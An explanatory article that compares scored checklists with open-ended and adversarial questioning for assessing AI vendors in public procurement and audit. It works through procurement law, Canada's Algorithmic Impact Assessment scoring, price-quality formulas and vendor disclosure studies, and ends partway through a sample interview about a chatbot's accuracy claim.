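# Open-ended questioning and scored checklists in AI procurement and audit

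## Two ways to assess an AI vendor or lab

Governments buy much of the AI they use from private companies, and outside auditors examine some of the firms that build the most advanced systems. In both cases, the assessor knows far less about the product or company than the seller does. The assessor can use a scored checklist or open-ended questioning. To assess bias testing, which checks whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others, a checklist might include the item "Is there a bias testing process? Yes, 5 points." An assessor using open-ended questioning might instead meet the vendor's engineers and say, "Show us the last bias test that changed the product." A vendor can satisfy the checklist item with a policy document, but to meet the open-ended request it needs a specific test, with a date, a result and a change in the software. Checklist scores are easier to add up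 and compare across ten vendors, because someone still has to judge what the engineers describe.

A scored checklist is a fixed list of items, each worth points or marked pass or fail, which a stated rule combines into a total or grade. In open-ended questioning, the questions have no preset answers, and the assessor decides what to ask next and what an answer is worth. An adversarial interview is a tougher version of this, in which the interviewer tries to find where a claim fails by asking for specifics, evidence and counterexamples, such as which test was run, who ran it and what it missed. Both kinds of questioning leave the assessor a good deal of discretion over what to examine and how to weigh it. A checklist removes most of that discretion during the assessment, although whoever wrote the items and set the points exercised plenty of it beforehand.

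People usually argue for one method or the other as a package, but each package bundles three choices that a buyer can make separately.

| Choice | Usual form in a scored checklist | Usual form in open-ended questioning |
|---|---|---|
| How to word the question | Closed: yes or no, or a figure | Open: "show us", "tell us about" |
| How to obtain the answer | A form that the vendor fills in | An interview or demonstration, with follow-up questions |
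| How to reach the verdict | A formula fixed in advance | Judgement, with written reasons |

A buyer could send the open question about bias tests to every bidder in writing, then have a panel score the replies from 0 to 5 against a description of what a 5 looks like. An auditor could ask a yes-or-no question in person and spend an hour probing the answer without scoring it. Some complaints about checklists are really about closed wording, or about letting vendors fill in the form unsupervised, and a buyer can fix either problem and still score the answers.

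### Four properties to compare

Validity is how well a result reflects the quality or risk that the assessor wants to measure. *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that predicts reoffending and has the same error rate for white and Black people, but its errors label Black people high risk and white people low risk. The program would get full marks on a checklist item about equal accuracy even though it is discriminatory.

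Reproducibility, or inter-rater reliability, is the extent to which different assessors reach the same result on the same case. If one official gives a vendor's project plan 12 out of 15 and a colleague gives it 6, reproducibility is poor. High reproducibility does not guarantee validity, because officials can agree on a score even when they all give credit for a worthless certificate.

Gameability is how far a vendor or lab can improve its result without improving what is being assessed. Zick and colleagues had a Harvard research group look for ways to defeat the purpose of a procurement checklist while complying with its text. Most of the tricks relied on reading a requirement narrowly. For instance, a vendor could escape a transparency requirement by claiming that its model for scoring cancer severity is too complex to explain. In many such applications, a simple model can be as accurate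 as a complex one, but an official who does not know that may not press further.

Gameability is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If a checklist awards five points for a bias testing process, vendors will write one to get the points. Open questions have the same weakness once vendors can predict them. A company that has been asked about its last bias test in three tenders will have an anecdote prepared for the fourth.

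Capture occurs when an assessor drifts towards the interests of the party it assesses because of money, access, career or familiarity. An auditor who hopes for the same client's business next year has a reason to report a serious failing as a minor one.

### Who does the assessing

Capture depends heavily on who the assessor is. A buyer, such as a city transport department, judges a product for its own use and can refuse to pay for it. A third-party auditor is neither the developer nor the buyer. An embedded evaluator is an outsider whom an AI company gives ongoing, employee-like access.

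Miranda Bogen, who started an AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-society organisation, led a team that examined hundreds of assessment efforts and placed them on two scales. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) explains that one scale measures scope, from exploratory testing with no set boundaries to specific checks of a single true-or-false statement. The other measures independence, from a developer's own staff to outsiders with no contract with the company. More independent assessors tend to have less access. An outsider can criticise freely but may be unable to confirm that the data a company hands over matches what its system does.

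New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of automated hiring tools against a specific bias metric, is near the specific and independent ends and is close to a one-item checklist. Bogen rates it as excellent for comparing organisations but poor at finding new forms of discrimination, and notes continuing debate over whether the chosen metrics reveal much. More broadly, Bogen worries that audits can become checkbox exercises that give false confidence. But a regulator who wants to trigger a penalty or block a sale may need a defined threshold, which free-ranging exploration does not provide.

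### Why public tenders pull towards scores

A public buyer has to follow a procedure and defend its choice of supplier, whereas a private firm may choose on a hunch. In a full tender, the government publishes a request for proposals (RFP), which sets out what it needs and the criteria for the award. Vendors reply with detailed written proposals. A panel of officials evaluates the proposals against those criteria, the government announces the award, and losing bidders can challenge it.

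The law regulates each of these steps. Under Article 67 of the European Union's 2014 procurement directive, in the title *Rules on Public Contracts*, award criteria may not give the buyer "unrestricted freedom of choice". The buyer must publish each criterion's relative weight, as a figure or a range, or rank the criteria by importance if objective reasons make weighting impossible. It must also be able to verify what bidders tell it. The heading of the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 13 June 2024* lists equal treatment and transparency as the principles of the directive's Article 18.

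British rules are similar. Under the *Procurement Act 2023*, a buyer must describe how it will assess tenders, state whether failing a criterion disqualifies a bid, and indicate the criteria's relative importance. *Module 7 assessment and award of contracts*, a government training document, adds that the criteria must be "sufficiently clear, measurable and specific". After a competitive tender, the buyer must give each bidder a summary explaining why its bid won or lost. The buyer may publish the award notice only after providing these summaries, according to the Procurement Pathway's *Procurement Act 2023* guidance, and the notice starts a mandatory standstill before the contract can be signed.

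None of this requires a spreadsheet, but published weights have to be applied to some kind of score, and marks out of ten are the obvious choice. Equal treatment also favours scoring, because an interviewer who spends an hour probing one bidder's weak answer but lets a rival's pass gives the first bidder a reason to complain.

The US Government Accountability Office rules on bidders' protests against federal agencies. Its annual report on them, GAO (2025), describes a case in which a buyer changed its mind about what mattered. The Air Force wanted portable satellite terminals, and one prospective bidder asked whether they had to hold a particular certification when the proposal was submitted. The Air Force said yes. That made certification a gate, a requirement that a bidder must meet and cannot offset with points earned elsewhere. ATP Gov offered a certified terminal for about $300 million.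 iGov offered one for about $180 million that it would have to modify and recertify, and the Air Force chose iGov.

ATP protested and won because the Air Force had announced one standard and applied another. The Air Force later made a reasonable case for its choice, arguing that iGov's terminal was much cheaper and met more of the optional requirements. But ATP had said during the protest that it would have offered a more capable terminal had it known that certification could wait. The Air Force refused to rerun the evaluation, the only such refusal that GAO reported for fiscal 2025. GAO reported none for fiscal 2026. The case matters for open-ended questioning because assessors often learn halfway through a good interview that the published criteria were the wrong ones. By then, they can't use what they have learned without reopening the tender.

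GAO received 1,688 protest cases in fiscal 2025, enough to worry an official. It sustained 53 (14%) of the 380 protests it decided on the merits, most often because the technical evaluation was unreasonable. The risk to agencies is higher than that, since many correct their own decisions before GAO rules, and protesters obtained some form of relief in 52% of cases. A record of scores against published criteria is probably easier to defend than notes of a conversation, but this is an inference, because GAO's figures do not separate evaluations that used points from those that used words.

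American law leaves more room for judgement than the European rules do. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.3* requires a solicitation to state whether the non-price factors together count for significantly more than price, about the same or significantly less. Agencies must judge proposals solely on the stated factors and document the strengths and weaknesses they find, but the regulation's *15.305 Proposal evaluation* lets them rate proposals with colours, adjectives, numbers or rankings. In one protest, GAO rejected a losing bidder's complaint that an agency had preferred a competitor's past performance although both firms held the same rating. The decision, excerpted in Wifcon's *FAR 15.305 (a)*, held that ratings are "merely guides for intelligent decision-making".

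A rewrite of the federal rules goes further in that direction. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) says that the rewrite gives contracting officers wider discretion in their exchanges with bidders and does not require them to hold discussions with everyone on the shortlist. It also predicts more variation between agencies and difficult legal questions about where clarification ends and negotiation begins. Officials who use this discretion should still expect losing bidders to read their reasoning. Under a proposed rule that the law firm Wiley summarises in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, an agency could give a protester who seeks higher-level review a redacted copy of the evaluation and the selection decision.

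### How seven US cities buy AI

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves. One procurement specialist showed the researchers how a past technology tender had run. Ten evaluators each scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met to discuss the scores and picked three vendors for a live demonstration.

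The criteria were mostly those used for ordinary software, such as security, ease of use, and compatibility with existing systems. Buyers tend to assume that ordinary software does what its makers programmed it to do, so they typically didn't ask whether an AI system would still work on data unlike its training data. One team bought a chatbot without raising the risk of false answers with the vendor.

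A better scorecard would still miss much of the AI that cities use, because it is acquired without a formal tender. Employees could buy cheap tools on a government purchasing card, below the price at which tender rules begin. They could also use free services, accept donated systems or "piggyback" on a contract that another government had negotiated. Vendors also added AI features to software that cities already had under contract. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities by routes other than a formal tender, based on what employees told them and not on a count of purchases. Some staff did not know what AI their own city was using. One said the city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues said it had.

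Zick and colleagues heard similar accounts from officials. One city used AI to analyse camera footage for a parking study in a historically over-policed neighbourhood. The project covered a single square, so it fell below the threshold for full review. In another case, a welfare case-management product turned out to use AI to decide which claims caseworkers saw first. No one had expected the product to include AI when the purchase began, so no AI checks applied.

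Three of the seven cities had responded with a separate AI review. An employee who wants a tool fills in a form or opens a ticket, and IT specialists assess the tool's risk, whatever its price. These reviews cover free and cheap products that a tender scorecard would miss, provided employees know they have to ask for one.

Some cities did put questions to vendors, including questions adapted from the FactSheet of the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. Vendors often declined to answer, citing intellectual property. City employees reported that vendors refused to give accuracy figures by demographic group, or to say whether they would train their models on city data. Whether a refusal stopped the purchase depended on the reviewer's authority. In one city, a vendor called basic performance information "proprietary", which city policy classed as an unacceptable answer, and the IT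 director rejected the product. In other cities, reviewers had no power to stop a purchase and many purchases went ahead anyway, a problem that better-worded questions do little to solve.

The researchers found participants through personal introductions, and large cities are over-represented. The interviews also date from the first year or so of municipal AI rules, so the refusal rate in particular may have changed since.

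### A checklist in a generalist's hands

Buyers also need to be able to judge the answers they get. A privacy manager in one of the seven cities told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for R-squared, a measure of how closely a model fits its data, but could not tell whether the figure it received was good.

Zick and colleagues' central argument in 2024 was that a checklist helps experts but cannot replace expertise. They studied two checklists, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*, and talked to officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They point out that pilots fly more safely with a checklist, but a passenger holding the same list cannot fly the plane. The Canadian directive, for example, requires testing systems for "unintended data biases". A vendor may respond with high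 accuracy figures for every race, gender and age group. An expert would ask whether the errors for each group are mostly false positives or false negatives. An official who knows procurement but not machine learning may find the figures convincing, and so accept an answer that is plausible but not satisfactory.

This does not show that open-ended questioning works better. An official who cannot interpret a bias report will not know what to ask next in an interview either, and a fluent sales team may do better in a conversation than on a form. Zick and colleagues found few blind spots in the lists and still thought they were useful, because experts can use them to avoid skipping a category and generalists can use them to see where they need help. Many of the city employees wanted more structure, in the form of clear thresholds or a third party to vet products for them.

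Zick and colleagues propose more experts, inside and outside government, and enough public disclosure for outsiders to catch what the experts miss. Some of the governments they spoke to already had technical units to provide this expertise. Officials there said that the hard part was persuading other agencies to come to them, and that a good deal of outreach brought in a few AI systems a year.

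## Building a scored checklist: items, weights and thresholds

The designer of a scored checklist chooses the items, describes what each mark means, sets the weights, picks a rule for combining the marks, and decides what consequences each total has. Even choices that look clerical can change who wins a tender or remove a safeguard from a benefits system.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a useful example because the government publishes its point values. The questionnaire accompanies the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which Zick and colleagues studied. The directive requires a federal department to complete the assessment before an automated decision system goes into production, publish the results, and meet the requirements for the system's impact level. The department answers the questions itself, even if a vendor built the system.

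The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, dated May 2026, lists 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, with higher scores indicating greater risk. The score as a percentage of the maximum determines the impact level. Level I (up to 25%) means little to no impact, Level II (26% to 50%) moderate impact, Level III (51% to 75%) high impact, and Level IV (76% and above) very high impact. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, which is what the department has done to manage the risks.

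### Choosing the items

A designer can start from the failures that matter and work back to evidence someone could check, such as the date of the last bias test and the error rates for each group.

Anything the designer leaves out of the checklist has no effect on the score, however serious it is. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised the Canadian form for such omissions. A completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews contained little about why the tool might go wrong, and the questions on training data covered only its general type. The paper contrasts this with China's filing system for algorithms, in which companies must discuss their design choices in short written answers.

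The Secretariat has since added questions on both subjects, as a comparison with an older version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page shows.

| Area | Older form: questions (maximum points) | May 2026 form: questions (maximum points) |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 16 (27) | 10 (22) |
| System | 1 (0) | 9 (17) |
| Algorithm | 2 (6) | 9 (15) |
| Decision | 2 (7) | 1 (8) |
| Impact | 20 (42) | 20 (52) |
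| Data | 10 (44) | 16 (55) |
| **All risk areas** | **51 (126)** | **65 (169)** |
| Consultations | 2 (2) | 4 (10) |
| Other mitigation | 32 (44) | 37 (67) |
| **All mitigation** | **34 (46)** | **41 (77)** |

The older form had two questions about the algorithm: whether it was a trade secret and whether it was hard to explain. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) adds questions on why the team chose its model, whether the training data represent the people the system serves, and whether any variable could act as a proxy for a protected characteristic such as race. The algorithm section still accounts for only 9% of the available risk points, up from 5%.

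### Describing what each mark means

Once the items are settled, assessors need to know what separates one score from the next. For the bias testing item, a buyer could award 0 for no test, 1 for a written policy without a test, 3 for a dated test with error rates for each group, and 5 for a test that led to a documented change and a retest. Assessors can then match the vendor's evidence to a description, whereas a scale from "poor" to "excellent" leaves each of them to decide what the scores mean.

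Canada's impact questions are closer to the second kind. For effects on rights, health or economic interests, the 2025 wording offers four labels, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", followed by a box for reasons. Published assessments show that people can read the labels differently. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an AI assistant that helps staff clear a backlog of pay cases. The department rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate because the assistant would reduce repetitive work and stress. The question did not specify harm, so this benefit added two points to the project's risk score.

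A low rating can also depend on whose experience a department considers. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment of a system that sorts Canadian visitor visa applications. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada put the system at Level II and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". One reason it gave was that the system can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically but leaves every refusal to an officer.

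The researchers compared the assessment with discussions among applicants on Reddit. Some applicants were waiting to take up a job or to bring over a parent before a birth, and for them a delay was itself a serious harm. Reddit users are not a representative sample, and their posts cannot show that the sorting system caused any particular delay. But the assessment gave little detail on how sorting affects processing, so a reader cannot rule out that it did.

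Das and colleagues count only nine of the 65 risk questions as asking for a long explanation. The 2025 wording attaches a "describe" box to many of the closed questions, but the box is useful only if somebody reads the answer. In one of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* from Employment and Social Development Canada, which runs employment insurance, the department explained its "little to no impact" ratings for rights and for equality with the same paragraph about reducing a backlog, which mentions neither rights nor equality. The points came from the label, so the missing explanation did not affect the score.

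### Setting the weights

A weight reflects a judgment about how much one item matters relative to the others. Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, written for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, reports that Canadian officials set the points for a question by judging its importance against the other questions. Some of the results are surprising. In the pay assistant's assessment, a connection to other IT systems added four points, while a moderate effect on health added two.

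Published weights can also mislead, because an item affects a ranking only if the bidders score differently on it. Suppose a city gives security 50% of the marks, accuracy 30% and support 20%. Bidders X and Y both score 10 out of 10 for security, so their ranking depends only on accuracy, where X scores 6 and Y scores 8, and support, where X scores 9 and Y scores 7.

- X receives 50 + 18 + 18 = 86.
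- Y receives 50 + 24 + 14 = 88.

If the city drops security and keeps the other two items in the same proportion, at 60% and 40%, X scores 72 and Y scores 76, so Y still wins. Security was half the original score but played no part in the choice between X and Y. The same would be true if security's weight were 5% or 95%, as long as the ratio of accuracy to support stayed the same.

The announcement may still have helped by discouraging vendors of insecure products from bidding. But if every serious bidder will pass an item, making it a pass-or-fail requirement has the same effect and leaves the marks for items on which bids differ. Before publishing the weights, a buyer can score a few imaginary bids, including a mediocre one and one with a serious flaw, to look for items that every serious bidder would pass.

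Items that add the same score for every system still matter when the total is compared with a fixed threshold. The older Canadian form added a point for each of five impact questions even when the answer was "little to no impact". Those five points did not help rank systems against each other, but they moved every system closer to the next level.

### Adding up or setting gates

The usual rule is to multiply each mark by its weight and add the results. It is easy to explain, but it lets a strength on one criterion offset any weakness on another. Suppose two criteria, support and fairness, count equally. One vendor scores 95 for support and 20 for fairness, and another scores 55 for both. The first wins by 57.5 to 55, although its product may treat some residents badly.

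The buyer could multiply the two marks and take the square root, which penalises an uneven record. The first vendor then gets 44 and the second still gets 55. A stricter rule takes the lowest mark as the overall grade, so the first vendor gets 20. Under that rule, however, the first vendor would not raise its grade by improving its support.

A gate deals with the same problem more openly. The buyer might require at least 40 for fairness and reject the first vendor before totaling the scores. Gates suit requirements that no buyer would trade away, such as a legal duty. They are a poor fit for anything a panel can only estimate, because scoring 39 instead of 40 eliminates a bidder. The buyer also has to enforce the gate, as the Air Force learned from the satellite-terminal protest.

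The Canadian score is a sum of points, with no minimum level for systems that could cause severe harm. The impact section is worth 52 of the 169 risk points (31%), so a system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would be rated Level II, "moderate impact". A real system with such severe effects would almost certainly score points for its data and decisions too. Still, a rule that placed any system with a "very high" effect on rights in at least Level III would prevent such a low rating.

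### Setting the thresholds

A threshold turns a small difference in points into a large difference in treatment. The Canadian form has an unusually sharp threshold, where a department deducts 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points and nothing if it earns less.

A system with 88 of 169 risk points scores 52%, which puts it in Level III. The deduction requires 80% of the 77 mitigation points, or 61.6, so a department with 61 points gets no deduction and its system stays in Level III. With 62 points, it gets the whole deduction, which lowers the risk score to 88 × 0.85 = 74.8, or 44%, and moves the system to Level II. With ordinary rounding, the deduction moves any system with a risk score from 86 to 100 from Level III to Level II.

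Departments must prepare contingency plans for Level III systems but not for Level II, and higher levels also require more human involvement in decisions. On the older form, a department could earn a mitigation point by logging when staff overrode the system. That point could decide whether the stricter rules applied, even if the system's main risk was something else, such as biased data.

According to the Secretariat's page, implementing the mitigation measures also "does not alter the impact level". These are the measures that the directive imposes after a system receives its level. To change the level, a department has to complete a new assessment, but that assessment would give credit for some of the same measures.

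A sliding deduction would be more gradual. If the department multiplied the 15% deduction by its share of the mitigation points, 61 points would reduce the risk score to 77.5 and 62 points would reduce it to 77.4. Both round to 46%, so the extra point would make almost no difference. Some systems would still fall just above or below the boundaries between levels, but the deduction would not add another threshold.

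Published scores do fall close to the threshold. On the older form, a department needed 37 of the 46 mitigation points to get the deduction. A work-permit assessment by IRCC (2023) had 35 and got no deduction. The pay assistant had exactly 37, which cut its risk score from 54 to 46. Neither department had much reason to look for extra points, because both systems would have been in Level II with or without the deduction.

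### When nobody knows the answer

The Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is strict for mitigation questions, because a department that cannot tell whether an audit trail exists gets no credit for one. But a department that does not know whether its system draws on several data sources gets the same risk score as one that has confirmed it does not, which is lenient. Not knowing is itself a risk, particularly with a vendor's product, so a safer rule would apply the highest plausible risk score until the department finds out.

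The 2025 wording partly does this. A department can now answer "unsure" when asked whether its training data are representative or biased, and must explain why. Whether "unsure" makes a system look riskier depends on how many points that answer carries.

One uncertain answer can change a system's level. Employment and Social Development Canada assessed two closely related models that sort a backlog of benefit recalculations. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the first lists 27 risk points and Level II, which required a peer review and a public notice. The second model, assessed on a later version of the form, had 30 points but was in Level I, which required neither. The later version presumably had a higher maximum score, so 30 points was a smaller percentage of the maximum than 27 had been on the earlier form.

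One question was whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. The department had answered yes for the first model and no for the second. A yes added three points, which would have raised the second model's score on the 126-point form from 30 (24%) to 33 (26%) and put it in Level II. There may have been a good reason for the change, but the form had no box for explaining it.

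The second assessment also contains a contradiction. The department said the system would connect to other IT systems, which added four risk points, but later said the information stayed in a closed system with no connection to any other, which earned a mitigation point. The system may have connected to something the respondent did not think of as external. A simple consistency check in the software would have flagged the conflicting answers.

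Peer review is supposed to catch mistakes like these. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the reviewer first checks the answers against the available evidence and confirms the level. If an answer needs correcting, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with it. But peer review is required only from Level II, so a department that wrongly rates its system Level I, by mistake or by giving false answers, avoids the review that would have found the error.

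Departments can also see their score before they commit to it. The Government of Canada's online *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* shows the current score and level. Teams could use an older version as often as they needed, and it kept their answers only in their own browser. This helps teams plan safeguards early, and it also lets them find out privately which answer would move their system down a level.

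### Combining quality with price

Tenders add another difficulty because the buyer has to put price and quality on the same scale. A common method gives the cheapest bid 100 price points and scores every other bid by dividing the lowest price by that bid's price and multiplying by 100. Suppose a city weights quality at 60% and price at 40%, and receives two bids. Bidder A scores 80 for quality and charges $100,000, while Bidder B scores 70 and charges $80,000. A gets 80 price points and B gets 100, so B wins with a weighted total of 82 to A's 80.

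- A receives 80 price points, for a total of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 80 = 80.
- B receives 100 price points, for a total of 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 100 = 82.

B wins. Now a third company, C, offers a poor product with a quality score of 20 for $50,000. C becomes the cheapest, so A's price points fall to 50 and B's to 62.5. The totals are now 68 for A, 67 for B and 52 for C. C comes last, but because it entered, A wins instead of B, although neither A nor B changed its bid.

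Decision analysts call this rank reversal. It happens because the lowest bid determines how many points each price difference is worth. A leads B by 6 points on quality whatever the lowest bid is, but B's lead on price is 8 points when the lowest bid is $80,000 and only 5 when it is $50,000. The two leads are equal at $60,000, so A wins if any bid is below that. If the city later disqualified C and recalculated, B would win again. A company that wanted A to win could arrange for a low bid that nobody expected to succeed.

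A minimum quality score of 50, applied before the price calculation, would exclude C but would not fix the formula. A bidder with a quality score of 50 and a price of $58,000 would meet the minimum and finish last with 70 points, and A would beat B by 71.2 to 71.0.

Scoring each price independently of the other bids solves this problem. The buyer can publish a ceiling price in advance and award points for the percentage by which each bid falls below it. Alternatively, the buyer can state a dollar value for each quality point, add that amount to the bid for every point short of 100, and choose the lowest adjusted price. A third method is to divide quality by price. The table shows all three methods applied to the same bids.

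| Method | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price divided by bid price, without C | 80 | 82 | | B |
| Lowest price divided by bid price, with C | 68 | 67 | 52 | A |
| Fixed ceiling of $120,000 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 35.3 | B |
| Fixed ceiling of $200,000 | 68 | 66 | 42 | A |
| Adjusted price, at $1,500 per quality point | $130,000 | $125,000 | $170,000 | B |
| Adjusted price, at $3,000 per quality point | $160,000 | $170,000 | $290,000 | A |
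| Quality points per $1,000 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.40 | B |

In the last five rows, C's presence does not affect the order of A and B. The winner still varies because the value of a quality point depends on the method. A scores 10 more quality points than B and costs $20,000 more, or $2,000 a point. With quality weighted at 60% and price at 40%, a quality point is worth $1,800 under a $120,000 ceiling, so B wins, and $3,000 under a $200,000 ceiling, so A wins. A city that sets its ceiling by adding a margin to its budget may be deciding the contract without realizing it.

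Dividing quality by price avoids the need for a ceiling, but the result depends on where the quality scale starts. If the city counts only the points above a minimum of 40, A has 40 points for $100,000 and B has 30 for $80,000, so A wins. Setting a dollar value for each quality point is probably the clearest option, because officials have to discuss how much they would pay for a better system before they see who is selling it. A dollar value is harder to agree on than "60% quality, 40% price", which is popular partly because it lets everyone postpone that discussion.

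Publishing weights of 60% for quality and 40% for price satisfies the European rule on publishing weights, but bidders cannot work out what a quality improvement is worth unless they also know the formula and, with the common method, the lowest price. The effect of the price weight also depends on the spread of bids. If all the prices are within 5% of the lowest, price changes the scores by less than two points.

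### What a checklist does well

The Canadian form at least makes departments consider a wide range of risks. The 2025 wording covers barriers for disabled people, the environment, and what happens if the system is down for a week, which a team of programmers might not think to ask about. A long list also gives a project leader a reason to invite lawyers and subject specialists. Canadian officials told Kaye that early assessments often came from IT departments and that quality improved when these other staff joined in.

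Scored checklists are also fast. The OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2019) gives a completion time of 35 minutes or more for an early version with around 60 questions. Collecting the information can take much longer, but still little time compared with the one to three months that the Secretariat suggests allowing for a peer review. A government with hundreds of systems could complete the form for all of them and send only the high-scoring ones to peer review, if the low scores are reliable.

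Comparing systems is also easier. Anyone can sort them by level, and IRCC's *CIMM* (2023) includes a written parliamentary question with a one-line request for the date and level of each assessment. Comparisons across versions of a form are less reliable. For example, of the two benefit models, the one with fewer points was in the higher level.

Perhaps the greatest advantage of a scored checklist is that it leaves a record outsiders can challenge. Employment and Social Development Canada published the points for every answer, so readers can tell that the answer about public scrutiny kept its second model in Level I. Canadian agencies had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them for systems at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the process, relies on these assessments because they are the main public source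 on the systems that affect his clients.

Tao, however, was most impressed by an analysis that IRCC published alongside one assessment, on how a work-permit system affected different groups. Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin influenced how the system sorted applicants, which they could not have learned from the score alone. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Canada's public register of 409 federal AI systems, where the entries describe technical capabilities but include little about the training and judgement that staff need to use them.

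## Asking open questions: written disclosures, interviews and demonstrations

A buyer can get answers to open questions in writing, in a meeting or by watching the product work. Written answers are the cheapest to collect, and the best direct evidence on them comes from the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, the form that some of the seven cities in Johnson and colleagues' study had adapted. It has 23 open-ended questions on subjects such as training data, performance and oversight, each with an empty box for the reply. The coalition now has more than 600 public-sector members, and it keeps completed forms in a public registry where governments can look for products.

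In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. The questions on the FactSheets were open, so the researchers had to score the answers to compare the forms and count how many vendors had left something out. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology that gives 1 for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial disclosure and 3 for substantive disclosure. Two researchers scored each answer separately and then settled their disagreements, which were mostly about whether a disclosure was partial or substantive.

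### What vendors wrote

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top mark on intended use and its limits. For training data, 22 forms got the lowest mark. One vendor wrote that its data were "collected with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Ten forms got the middle mark, typically for naming a type of data, such as government web pages or old permit files. Even those vendors rarely said where the data came from, so a city could not tell whether the permit files resembled its own.

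The FactSheet has questions on how vendors measure performance and how well the product currently performs. Of 39 vendors, 21 gave no results, though 18 of those named a metric. Others gave a number without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset. Some gave business figures instead. One claimed to cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent, which may be true and useful, but a buyer cannot learn from it how many of the reports contain mistakes.

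In interviews, vendors explained why. Many saw the form as advertising, since the registry might be the first place a customer came across their product. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". They also worried that competitors could use public-records requests to get anything they wrote, and one called its methods "our edge". Others did not know the answers because they had built their products on models from larger companies, which had not told them what the training data contained.

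Kuehnert and colleagues advise local governments not to rely on the FactSheet for rigorous technical evaluation, and the coalition not to base a quality certificate on it alone. They recommend using it to start a conversation and supplementing it with independent audits, pilots and reports from governments that have already bought the product. A vague answer can still help if someone follows it up. For example, one vendor wrote that it handled bias through "a mandatory human review process". A buyer could ask who the reviewers are, what they look at and how often they overrule the system.

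Vendors tend to answer an open question with marketing when nobody follows up, at least when the answer is voluntary and likely to become public. Better wording would probably not fix this, because the question about current performance was already fairly direct. But the study does not show that closed questions do better, because it had no comparison group of vendors filling in a checklist. A vendor that leaves an open question blank might just as easily tick "yes" on a checklist. The vendors had also chosen to take part in a coalition about responsible AI, so others may disclose even less. The scores measured only how much vendors disclosed, so they do not show whether the disclosures were true.

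### Following one claim to the evidence

In an adversarial interview, the assessor picks one claim and keeps asking about it until the vendor produces evidence or runs out of answers. A workable order is:

1. **Take one claim that matters to the decision.** "Our product is highly accurate" is too vague to test. "It answers 90% of residents' questions correctly" is specific enough.
2. **Ask for a recent instance.** "When did you last measure that?" is harder to answer from a brochure than "How do you measure accuracy?" A real test has a date and somebody who ran it.
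3. **Ask for the document or log.** A vendor worried about public-records requests may prefer to show it on a screen. The assessor should then write down its title, date and main figures, because there will be no copy to check later.
4. **Ask what would show the claim to be false.** A company that tracks accuracy should be able to name a result that would worry it. If it can't think of one, the claim may be only a slogan.
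5. **Put the same question separately to an engineer and a salesperson.** Different answers do not prove that anyone is lying, but they show the buyer which parts of the claim to pin down in the contract.
6. **Request a live run on the buyer's own cases.** The vendor should not have seen them before, and the buyer should agree on the right answers in advance and remove any personal details.

The last step also works for a vendor that has built on someone else's model. The vendor may know nothing about the training data, but buyers can still see how the product handles their own cases. A vendor team that has been coached, or has had an AI system write its answers, will get through the first two steps more easily than the last.

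Questioning vendors about every claim takes a long time. If each claim takes an hour, covering all 23 FactSheet questions with ten vendors would take 230 hours. A buyer could instead read the written answers, choose the two or three claims the decision depends on, and question only the shortlisted vendors about them.

A less adversarial approach may also draw out more candid answers. An agency official told Kuehnert and colleagues that one vendor gave an honest but imperfect answer because it felt safe in the relationship and knew the question was not a "gotcha". A vendor that loses a contract for admitting a bad test result will probably keep quiet about the next one. An assessor can press hard for evidence and still give credit for a candid answer, especially if a rival has claimed to have no failures. Even so, a bidder in a competitive tender knows the panel is judging it and is likely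 to be more guarded than a long-standing supplier.

### A sample exchange about "90% accuracy"

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about building permits, and a vendor claims 90% accuracy. The assessor asks the vendor's engineer, "Ninety per cent of what?" The engineer says the company ran a test of 500 questions in March. "Who wrote them?" Company staff did, using the same web pages the chatbot searches. "How many did it get right?" The engineer checks and says 360, which is 72%.

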